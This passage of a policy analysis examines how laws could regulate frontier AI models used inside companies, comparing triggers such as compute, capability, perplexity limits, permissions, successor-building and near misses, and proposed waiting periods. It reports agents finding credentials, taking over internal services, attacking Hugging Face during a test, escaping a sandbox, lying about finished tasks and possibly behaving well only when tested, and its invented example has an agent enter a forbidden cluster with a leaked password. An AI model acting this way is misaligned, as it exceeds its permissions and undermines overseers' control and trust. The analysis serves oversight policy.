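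Fennimore never has to publish a transparency report, because it never deploys the model. It has no federal filing to make, and it doesn't have to tell any state the date staff began using the model unless that date appears in a risk summary or incident report. Before January, it must complete whatever review it committed to for extensive internal use in its framework, but it doesn't have to wait for an official to read the results.

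If Fennimore had done the same work two years earlier, from late 2025 to August 2026, only the California duties would have applied, starting on January 1, 2026. If it had kept its staff and computers out of New York and Illinois, it would have avoided New York's law and the Illinois registration rule.

A change in revenue would make an even bigger difference. If Fennimore had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing, it would not be a large developer in any of the three states, so the requirements for a framework, registration, quarterly summaries and an audit would not apply. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. Most of the duties therefore depend on the company having sales, even where they can cover a model it does not sell.

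The FRONTIER Act would narrow this gap by basing company size on spending as well as revenue. A company would count as large if, over three years, it spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenue above $50 million. A company that sold nothing would still fall outside that category, however much it spent on a model for its own use.

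## Triggers that do not depend on calling something deployment

A company's revenue, release plans and idea of "extensive" use are poor guides to when a model inside it becomes dangerous. A duty could start instead at an event that the company can date, whatever it calls the work. There are six main candidates, and laws or companies already use some of them:

| Trigger | Event that starts the duty | Who uses or proposes it |
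|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Training passes a set number of operations | California and New York (10<sup>26</sup>); the EU (10<sup>25</sup>) |
| Running computation | All copies of a model together pass a set number of operations | Kwon and Casper discuss it |
| Capability threshold | A test shows that a model has reached a defined level of ability | Company frameworks; the EU's Code of Practice |
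| Permissions | A copy of a model can first do something on a list, such as change training code | Part of Kwon and Casper's functional test |
| Building a successor | A model's work first goes into another frontier model | Charnock and colleagues, among their privileged tasks |
| Incident or near miss | The company finds that a model got around its controls | State laws, mostly for serious harm; the FRONTIER Act more broadly |

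### Computation used in training

Before training starts, a company can estimate how much computation it will take from the number of chips and the length of the run, so a duty based on that estimate can begin before there is a model to use. But training computation has become a much worse guide to what a model can do.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and some far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). backslashN notes in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the totals include reinforcement learning. A commenter points out that McCandlish said "most", so the largest Claude models may still exceed 10<sup>26</sup>.

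Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects the problem to grow because, as AI speeds up research on training methods, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Companies would still need enormous computing power for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data, but the size of any single run would not reflect the total.

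A company can therefore stay below the 10<sup>26</sup> trigger just by training its models efficiently. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could also stop a training run slightly short of it, or train several smaller models that work together as agents. It could also dispute whether failed experiments and the compute used to generate data count towards the total.

McCandlish said that relying only on the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. His claim is hard to check, since he also said Anthropic does not know how much computation other developers use. California's definition of a reportable incident was another obstacle, because it mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm.

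Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower figure would impose costs on smaller developers and help better-funded ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his point that the figure is about a hundredth of the 10<sup>27</sup> operations associated with leading models. That comparison looks weaker now that Anthropic has said most of its own models fall below 10<sup>26</sup>. Sacks's worry about cost is reasonable if crossing the threshold means paying for an audit, but much less so if the company only has to send a short notice, or if small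 companies are exempt, as they are from most of the state duties.

### Computation used in running the model

A count of running computation would cover all the operations a model performs after training ends. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight in use for every token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. A company that logs tokens can therefore keep the total automatically.

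The count would rise quickly during any large use, including a safety evaluation like OpenAI's in July, but it measures the amount of use rather than its danger. A fixed limit would also allow more work each year as models became more efficient.

A company could most easily evade the trigger by restarting the count with every new checkpoint. To prevent this, the total would have to include everything the company derived from the same initial training run, as the European Commission's guidelines do when they define a single model. The company could still use distillation to avoid the trigger, by training a smaller model on the large one's outputs and then using the smaller model for most of its work at a fraction of the computation.

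No company publishes a running total for each model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes showing the public how a developer divides its computing power. This company-wide breakdown would not show when one model passed a limit, but producing it would require some of the records needed for per-model totals.

### Capability thresholds

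Of the triggers on this list, a capability threshold is the most closely tied to what regulators care about, which is what the model can do. It is also the one companies have the most experience with. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks for severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks set capability thresholds, and eight described conditions for halting development. Only six covered automated AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon.

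The three largest developers differed in how clearly their frameworks applied to a model that stayed in-house. These were the versions in force in December 2025:

| Company and framework | Threshold for automated AI research | What reaching a threshold required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | "AI Self-improvement", with High and Critical levels | At High, security controls during development and other safeguards before deployment; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
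| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Autonomous AI research and development | Stronger security and deployment measures, matched to the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Critical Capability Levels for machine-learning research | Mitigations, because without them the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm |

OpenAI's framework was the most explicit. At the Critical level, it required safeguards "irrespective of deployment plans", so they applied even if the company kept a model for internal use. At the High level, a model that reached the threshold for AI research ability needed only security controls before OpenAI's staff could use it, unless OpenAI treated that use as deployment. Security controls protect the weights from theft, but they do little to stop an agent from misusing access the company has given it.

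OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 resembled what the Critical level called for, because the company restricted the model on preliminary evidence, more than three weeks before it announced that Astra had met the threshold. A rule that applied only after a final result would not have required restrictions during those weeks.

Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment test of Claude Mythos Preview because staff were about to get access to the model, regardless of how it had scored. The test was short, but it had a fixed point in the process, before staff access. A capability threshold has no fixed date, because the developer's duty begins only when someone runs the test for that capability. A model could have a dangerous ability for weeks while its developer was testing for something else.

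The trigger also misses abilities that nobody thought to test, and it depends on testers drawing out the model's full abilities. A company could game it by testing late, testing half-heartedly or choosing a threshold that no model will reach for years. All twelve frameworks also allow updates, so a company can move a threshold as a model approaches it. The EU's Code of Practice offers a partial remedy by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one above what the model has reached.

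### The proposal for limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a capability measure that every developer could share. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gave probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub> to the n tokens that actually came next, then:

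log-perplexity = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>) / n

Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large amount of data. On OpenAI's measure, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and 机器之心 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732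 in November.

Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, endorsed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

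Altman and Brockman proposed that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They did not say where the limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Perplexity suits internal use unusually well as a trigger because a company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and before any employee has used the model. The measurement is the same whether the company plans to sell the model, study it or use it to build the next one. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

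Comparing companies would be harder because OpenAI calculates its scores on its own internal source code, as Cornelißen notes in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Mowshowitz points out that scores also change with the data and with how a model divides text into tokens. The same threshold could therefore be strict for OpenAI but loose for Google. An outside body could reduce this problem by testing every model on the same hidden text and counting by character instead of by token, but it would need access to unreleased models.

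### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic responded within two weeks with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures and praised OpenAI for sharing the data. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which is responsible for much of what recent models can do. 机器之心 gives the figures for several OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks:

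| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's records show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

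A limit on loss would also be easy to game. Kaplan notes that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without hurting the finished product, for instance by changing how the last part of pretraining tapers off or adding a second training objective. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. A company could lower its model's score on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

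Finally, a limit might push companies towards a riskier way of making models. A developer that could not improve pretraining would probably rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach bad habits if the rewards have flaws. Anthropic compared four models of different sizes that went through later training together. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, the larger models did better, with scores falling steadily from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). This is weak evidence because it covers only four models from one company. Kaplan also acknowledges that the largest model was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only because of that.

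OpenAI's serious concern on the other side is that as pretraining improves, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this but thinks the monitors will improve along with the models. That may be true of monitors that watch actions, but improving a monitor doesn't let it read reasoning that the model didn't write down.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure it would slow progress that much, particularly because developers would put more effort into everything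 else.

Perplexity is therefore better as an early warning than as a limit on its own. Kaplan's data show how such a warning could work for models inside a company. Anthropic listed three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and confirmed that the one with the lowest loss was the strongest it was then using internally. That model had a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on sale, and its capability score was almost seven points higher. Anyone with access to the loss and capability figures would have known that Anthropic had a stronger model than any it was selling.

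### Permissions

A permissions trigger would apply the first time a copy of a model is allowed to do something on a fixed list, such as change training code, start training runs, reach the internet or alter the software that monitors it. The date is usually in the company's access settings. Nobody would have to decide whether the project is research or whether the company relies on the results.

The trigger should depend on what a copy of a model can do. A rule about permissions that a manager "grants" would have missed much of what went wrong at OpenAI, where agents found credentials and reached systems that nobody had meant to open to them.

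A trigger based on a model's access would miss harm that needs no special access. A model that only answers questions could give researchers subtly bad advice, or write flawed training examples that a person then copies into the next model's data. The trigger would also cover many harmless cases, since even a weak coding tool usually needs to change some files.

Companies could evade the trigger by having an employee approve every action without reading it, so that the model formally had no power to act. A model with no permissions of its own could also act through another AI system that has them. The rule would have to count anything a model can do through other software and disregard approvals by people who do not review the work.

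OpenAI's new monitoring rule already uses a form of this trigger, since it applies to capable models that use tools.

### Use in building a successor

This trigger would apply when a company first accepts a model's work for use in developing another frontier model. The work might be a change to the training code, a batch of training data, or a test result that helps the company decide whether to continue. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for information about such work before release.

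The trigger targets faults that pass from one model to the next and research that speeds itself up. It would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face while taking a test, and it would not apply to an agent that damaged the company's other systems.

At a company where agents write much of the research code, the first contribution could come within days of the first use, so the trigger would show little more than that researchers had the model. A higher threshold, such as a quarter of the work on the next model, would identify a bigger change. Anthropic proposes publishing the share of AI research that AI performs, and Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this share and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. But people would have to agree on how to count the share, since a hundred small code fixes may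 matter less than one decision about what data to use.

A company could avoid the trigger by having staff rewrite the model's code before using it, or by calling the next model an update. It could also put the model's work in a general software library that every project uses. Version histories would expose some of this, but they would not show an idea that an engineer got from a conversation with the model.

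### Incidents and near misses

Regulation triggered by an incident comes too late for whoever suffers the first one. But an incident is hard evidence that the company's controls failed, and this trigger works even if nobody predicted the right danger.

Most existing reporting duties apply only when there is serious harm or a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A near-miss trigger would apply earlier, when a company found that a model had gained unauthorised access, left its test environment or interfered with monitoring, even if no harm resulted. At OpenAI, the agents' takeover of a shared internal service would have met this test by July 5, 2026, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

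According to Constantin, OpenAI voluntarily paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after such an event, when an agent escaped a training sandbox, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company that pauses alone loses time to competitors that had the same kind of incident and carried on, which is an argument for applying the trigger to every company.

A company can game an incident trigger by not looking for incidents. If its monitoring is poor, it will find few, and managers can record an escape as a software bug. If the definition of an incident is too broad, a regulator could receive far more reports of minor misbehaviour than it could usefully read. Limiting the trigger to unauthorised access and tampering would exclude most of these reports, such as those of an agent lying about finishing a task.

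### One model from training to release

Suppose a company called Tarrant begins training a model called Heron on January 1, 2027. Training runs for 60 days at 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day. Heron uses 200 billion weights for each token, and each Heron agent reads and writes 50 million tokens a day. One agent uses 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, by the rule of two operations per weight per token.

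For the example, assume these thresholds:

- Training computation: 10<sup>25</sup> operations, with 10<sup>26</sup> shown for comparison.
- Running computation: 10<sup>24</sup> operations across all copies.
- Capability: Heron can finish, without help, half of a set of research tasks that take a skilled person a week.
- Permissions: Heron can change training code or start training runs without a person's approval.
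- Successor: Tarrant accepts any of Heron's work into its next frontier model.
- Near miss: Tarrant finds that a copy of Heron has gained access that nobody authorised.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Staff with access | Agents running | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 10 | Training reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Training team | 0 | Training computation |
| March 1 | Training ends at 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Training team | 0 | None |
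| March 3 | Testers try Heron in a sandbox with safeguards off and no network | 12 | A few | None |
| March 8 | Researchers start using it to write code, which people must approve | 40 | 100 | None |
| March 11 | An engineer accepts Heron's script for filtering the next model's training data | 40 | 100 | Successor |
| March 22 | Agents may change training code and start small training runs by themselves | 200 | 500 | Permissions |
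| April 5 | Tarrant opens Heron to all staff | 3,000 | 2,000 | None |
| April 19 | An agent finds a password in a log and enters a computing cluster that it has no right to use; monitoring stops it | 3,000 | 2,000 | Near miss |
| April 25 | Total use passes 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 3,000 | 2,000 | Running computation |
| May 3 | Tests show that Heron can do half of the week-long tasks | 3,000 | 2,000 | Capability |
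| June 14 | Tarrant releases Heron to the public | Public | – | External release |

Ignoring the small amount used in tests, 100 agents use 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations from March 8 to 21. Over the next two weeks, 500 agents add 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. From April 5, 2,000 agents use 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> a day, and the total passes the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> on April 25. The date depends heavily on the limit. If the limit were ten times lower, Tarrant would reach it on March 29. If it were ten times higher, internal use at the same rate would not reach it until December, long after release.

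Staff used Heron for 14 weeks before the public could. All the triggers applied before release, but their order is not very reassuring. Heron could probably do the week-long tasks on March 8, but the capability trigger did not apply until eight weeks later, because Tarrant had not finished the tests. By then, Heron had been changing the training code for six weeks. If Tarrant had run the same tests before giving Heron to researchers, the capability trigger would have come before every other trigger except the one for training computation.

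A perplexity limit could have applied to Heron in February, when pretraining ended. But it might never have applied if most of the model's research ability came from reinforcement learning.

Heron never reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it is not a frontier model under California's or New York's law. Neither law would require the near miss on April 19 to be reported, even if it had caused a disaster.

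### Combining triggers

No single trigger would have handled Heron well, but together they could cover each other's gaps. The easiest to defend is a mechanical trigger for notice. At 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, Tarrant would have to notify a regulator. The regulator would learn about Heron on January 10, seven weeks before training ended. The notice would not show whether Heron was dangerous, so it would be a poor reason to stop anything, but the regulator would know which company to ask.

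A capability trigger is a better basis for review, because a review takes a lot of work and should depend on what the model can do. The trigger needs a deadline for the tests, or a company can postpone it by postponing them. A natural deadline is the point when the model would get new permissions. For example, Tarrant could be required to finish testing Heron's research and hacking abilities before letting it change training code or reach the internet. Researchers could still try it on old bugs in the meantime. The tests would also need containment, since the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

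Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a duty applies when a company meets one condition or only when it meets several. OpenAI's monitoring rule requires both high capability and the use of tools, which keeps the burden low. But a company can avoid such a rule by not meeting one of the conditions, and one wrong measurement can exempt a dangerous model. Requiring only one condition is safer but covers far more harmless work. It makes sense to require only one for light duties, such as notice and logging, and several for a duty that would stop research.

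Kaplan also favours combining measures. According to 机器之心, he would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add a broad capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research and how much people still take part in it. This is sensible, but with so many measures a company could point to one that looked fine, so the rule would have to state in advance which result triggers which duty.

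Assessments on a fixed schedule can serve as a backstop. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts Senate proposal under which large developers would hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Nobody can manipulate the dates, and regular assessments could detect gradual changes that no single event would reveal. But Heron is released only 105 days after its training ends, so one assessment could take place just before the end of training and the next after the release.

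An incident or near miss should override the other triggers. Heron enters the forbidden cluster two weeks before Tarrant has the capability results, and a regulator should not have to wait for those results to ask what happened. The near miss would also be a reason to check the thresholds, since a model that can get around its controls has shown a dangerous ability before the test results are in.

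## Waiting periods and rules that tie internal use to release

Once everyone agrees that a trigger has applied to a new model, someone still has to decide what the company must do. Four proposals from the second half of 2026 would let a company finish building a model but restrict how staff could use it. Three would set a fixed waiting period, and the fourth would make researchers wait until the company released the model to the public.

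### The four rules

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes the broadest restriction. Staff could use a new checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after the company filed the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so an auditor can later check which model staff are running without keeping a copy of it.

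A legislature would set the wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum level of ability would keep harmless models out of the rule. A company could not avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps, because the comparison is always with a model that has already waited. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint for a specific incident, and lawmakers or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

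Amodei would restrict less of the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he includes "speed limits" among his five principles for legislation and suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. During that time, the company will not use a new frontier model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the text quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Under this wording, staff could still use the model on its first day to draft contracts or study its safety.

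The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests a much longer wait as one of several options in *How to pace the US frontier*. Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier would be allowed to do AI research or assist with it.

The remaining proposal, from Brinton (2026) in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, sets no waiting period and would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research.

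| Proposal | What the company may not do with a new model | When the clock starts | What is exempt | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Use it internally, for 10 to 90 days | When the company files the checkpoint's hash | Safety testing, further training of the same weights, named emergencies | An auditor |
| Amodei | Use it to help build the next model, for perhaps 60 to 90 days | When training ends | Under Anthropic's 14-day version, everything except capability research | His wider plan includes auditors and outside evaluators based in the company |
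| AI Futures Project | Use it for AI research, for nine months | When training ends | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring | Outside auditors, who decide what counts as AI research |
| Brinton | Use it for internal research until release | No clock | Work other than research | Anyone can see the release; checking use would take access to company records |

The rules would have allowed research use of Heron, the invented model that finished training on March 1, 2027, on very different dates. Tarrant's researchers began using it on March 8. If Tarrant had filed the hash on March 1, Wang's shortest wait would have ended on March 11, three days after the researchers actually started. Amodei's would have ended between April 30 and May 30. Brinton's rule would have kept Heron out of research until its release on June 14. The nine-month rule would have kept it out until December 1, five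 and a half months after the public got it.

The rules also differ in scope. Wang's rule would have prevented Heron's near miss on April 19 if the wait had been at least 50 days. Amodei's would still have allowed the agent to run if it was working on something other than capability research.

The end of training is an imprecise start for a waiting period, because a company can keep training a model after calling it finished. Tying the period to a hash of the model is more precise, but then even a minor repair starts a new wait. Staff might have to keep using a flawed checkpoint for weeks before they could use the corrected one, since Wang's emergency exception covers only specific incidents.

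### How far ahead the in-house models are

Brinton's evidence is a chart from METR's study of Anthropic. The chart compares the company's public models with the ones its staff were using, based on scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. It dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

Brinton averaged the daily gap between internal and public capabilities from late February to late September 2026. The average was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable.

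Other scores on the same index allow a rough conversion from points to time. OpenAI's scores rose by about 20 points a year between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so 5 points is about three months of progress. Progress sped up over those years, so the lag in 2026 was probably shorter.

The average could understate the lead that matters for AI research. If the researchers closest to a model had it before most employees did, their lead began earlier than the chart shows. The gap also varies considerably from month to month, and was almost seven points in November by Kaplan's figures. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, and that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A five-point lead on such tasks could be larger or smaller in open-ended research.

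### What each rule would cost in time

Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every 120 days, and its researchers normally start using each one on the day training ends. During a required waiting period, they use the previous model instead. If research with the previous model goes at a fraction r of the speed possible with the new one, a wait of w days adds w × (1 − r) days to the work on the next model. With r at 0.8, a 60-day wait adds 12 days.

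The formula works only when the wait is shorter than the time between models. Under the nine-month rule, researchers would start each round with a model two generations old, working at r² of full speed, and switch partway through to a model one generation old. With r at 0.8, they would work for 100 days at 64% speed and 70 days at 80%, so each model would take 170 days.

The table gives results for r at 0.8 and at 0.5, assuming that every new model is strong enough to come under each rule, that each model takes 120 days of work at full speed, and that the rule has been in force long enough for the schedule to settle. The results for Brinton's rule are also based on the company releasing its models 105 days after training, as Tarrant did with Heron.

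| Rule | Wait in days | Days per model if r = 0.8 | Days per model if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Wang, shortest wait | 10 | 122 | 125 |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 | 123 | 127 |
| Amodei, shorter wait | 60 | 132 | 150 |
| Amodei and Wang, longest wait | 90 | 138 | 165 |
| Brinton, release after 105 days | 105 | 141 | 173 |
| AI Futures Project, nine months | 270 | 170 | 250 |
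| Brinton, release on the day training ends | 0 | 120 | 120 |

If r is 0.8, three models that would take the company about a year with no rule would take 36 days longer with a 60-day wait and 150 days longer with a nine-month wait. Anthropic's voluntary wait would add about eight days.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) also find modest delays, using a more elaborate calculation based on AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research would continue with an AI model that was only slightly behind. In September, Amodei had argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time.

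A fixed wait adds a larger percentage to the time between stronger models when that cycle is shorter. With r at 0.8, a 60-day wait lengthens a 120-day cycle by 10% and a 30-day cycle by about 38%. AI Futures Project sees this as a reason for people who doubt that AI research will speed itself up to accept such a rule, since they would expect it to change little.

### Whether a release rule would hasten dangerous releases

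Under Brinton's rule, a company could avoid the whole delay by releasing each model on the day training ended. That would be a bad incentive when a model is as good at hacking as Astra, because the company can't undo an attack that a customer has carried out.

Public release and internal research use carry separate risks, so a model can be too dangerous for the public without being too dangerous for AI research, contrary to Brinton's title. For example, a model could be unsafe to sell because criminals would use it for hacking, yet do little harm if trusted staff used it to tidy a dataset. Another model could be safe in a customer's chat window but dangerous if it had permission to change training code.

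His better argument is that the lag hides what companies can do and, he writes, "heats up the AI arms race unnecessarily". *Beware delaying public deployment* also warns against holding a model back from the public unless the company delays development and internal use as well. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then withheld from public release for four months. A rule that slows release but not research lengthens the period in which only the company has the model.

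"Publicly released" would also need a careful definition. A company could sell a model at an absurdly high price, or limit customers to a few questions a day, and use it freely in-house. *Model access for third parties* points out that outsiders can be at a disadvantage even after release, because the safeguards on their copy may not apply to insiders. The definition would also need to cover models that are later withdrawn. If a withdrawn model no longer counted as released, Anthropic's researchers would have had to stop using Fable when the company withdrew it in June, and a government order about customers would also have halted some of the company's research.

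The nine-month rule avoids the bad incentive to release early because its clock starts when training ends, so an early release gains the company no research time. The public would still usually get the model before the company could use it for research. AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and thinks it would give society more time to respond.

Outsiders could also get access without a public release. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* suggests opening internal models to other companies' safety teams, and possibly to investigators such as METR. It argues that teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have found problems OpenAI missed in the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. Sharing a dangerous model this way would spread knowledge of it to far fewer people than a release would, but the company would have to trust its rivals with a model it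 had good reason to protect.

### Testing and training during the wait

Testers need to give an agent realistic work to judge it. To learn whether a model sabotages code, they might have it repair a large program over several days, and some of the repairs may be good enough to keep. If the company keeps them, the test has become ordinary use. Wang's rule therefore needs a condition on what happens to the output. Requiring the company to discard it would be simple but would waste some useful work.

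Amodei's rule depends on a different distinction, because it restricts only research that improves capabilities. AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this research very hard to separate from safety research, since most research probably mixes the two. It suggests allowing safety research on a set share of the company's computers and requiring the company to publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could read. However, researchers might avoid using the company's best methods in safety experiments for fear of revealing them, which would make the experiments less realistic.

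Training can also continue during a wait. Wang considered blocking it but decided against it for two reasons. Developers would set aside fewer checkpoints for testing if they had to stop training each time. They would also keep finding better training methods during the delay and apply them all at once when it ended, producing a larger jump in ability.

If waiting periods can overlap, the model that testers examined soon falls behind the one staff use. A company could file a new checkpoint every day, and after the first wait its staff would always have one exactly 10 or 90 days old, depending on the length of the wait. Each checkpoint would have waited the full time, but testers could hardly examine every one from scratch, so they would have to rely partly on results from earlier versions.

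A more serious problem is that a model can do harm while it is training or being tested. All four rules would probably have allowed OpenAI's July tests and the training that came before them. Without containment, a waiting period could just move the danger from the research staff's computers to the testers'.

### Rivals that do not have to wait

An American law requiring a waiting period would not bind Chinese companies. AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capabilities at about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because many Chinese advances come from copying American methods and training on American models' answers. The United States could also drop the rule if its lead became too small.

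On those estimates, a 60-day wait looks short enough to preserve the American lead. The nine-month rule is harder to judge. If researchers are 80% as fast with the previous generation of models, the rule would cause a five-month delay over three models, which is within the range of the current lead. If they are only half as fast, the delay would be 13 months, so the rule might last for only a model or two before the government felt pressure to lift it. These comparisons assume that Chinese companies would keep their present pace, but they might slow down if they had weaker American models to learn from.

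Brinton's rule does less well here, because early releases would give Chinese companies stronger models to copy sooner. But rivals could also steal a secret model, and delaying its internal use would do nothing to prevent that. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that merely storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable security risk, since someone might steal them.

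Others think these rules are too weak. Lifland (2026), writing for AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

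A wait of 60 or 90 days is far too short if Lifland is right about the years required, and if Amodei is right that companies can make AI safe without stopping, delaying superintelligence by a few months adds only a little time. The waits are easier to defend as time to test a model before it works on its successor, which would be useful even if they barely slowed the race.

### Problems that take longer to appear

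Ten or 14 days is short even by current testing standards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That is four weeks, twice Anthropic's wait. In 2025, METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active evaluation.

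Häggström finds the 14-day wait almost laughably inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that Claude would go through six more generations after AI research began to improve itself rapidly. Six waits would add up to 84 days, and research would continue with older models throughout. Anthropic did call its wait a "first small step", and 14 days is an improvement on the 24 hours it allowed for Mythos Preview.

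Some problems may not show up in four weeks either. Wang mentions large groups of agents, long tasks and models with memory, and would lengthen the wait as models become more capable. But a longer wait helps only if the tests resemble the eventual use. A dozen copies of a model in a sandbox may never behave like the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July tests, however long the tests run.

A company could also file a hash and do nothing until the wait expired. In drug and chemical law, officials review an application during the 30-day and 90-day waits. A waiting period for AI models could pass without anyone outside the company examining them, unless the law also required tests and let someone extend the wait if the results were bad. Wang allows for a waiting period that ends when the company meets a condition instead of on a date. That would give the company a reason to start testing at once, but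 also a reason to choose tests it expected to pass, so a minimum number of days would still be useful.

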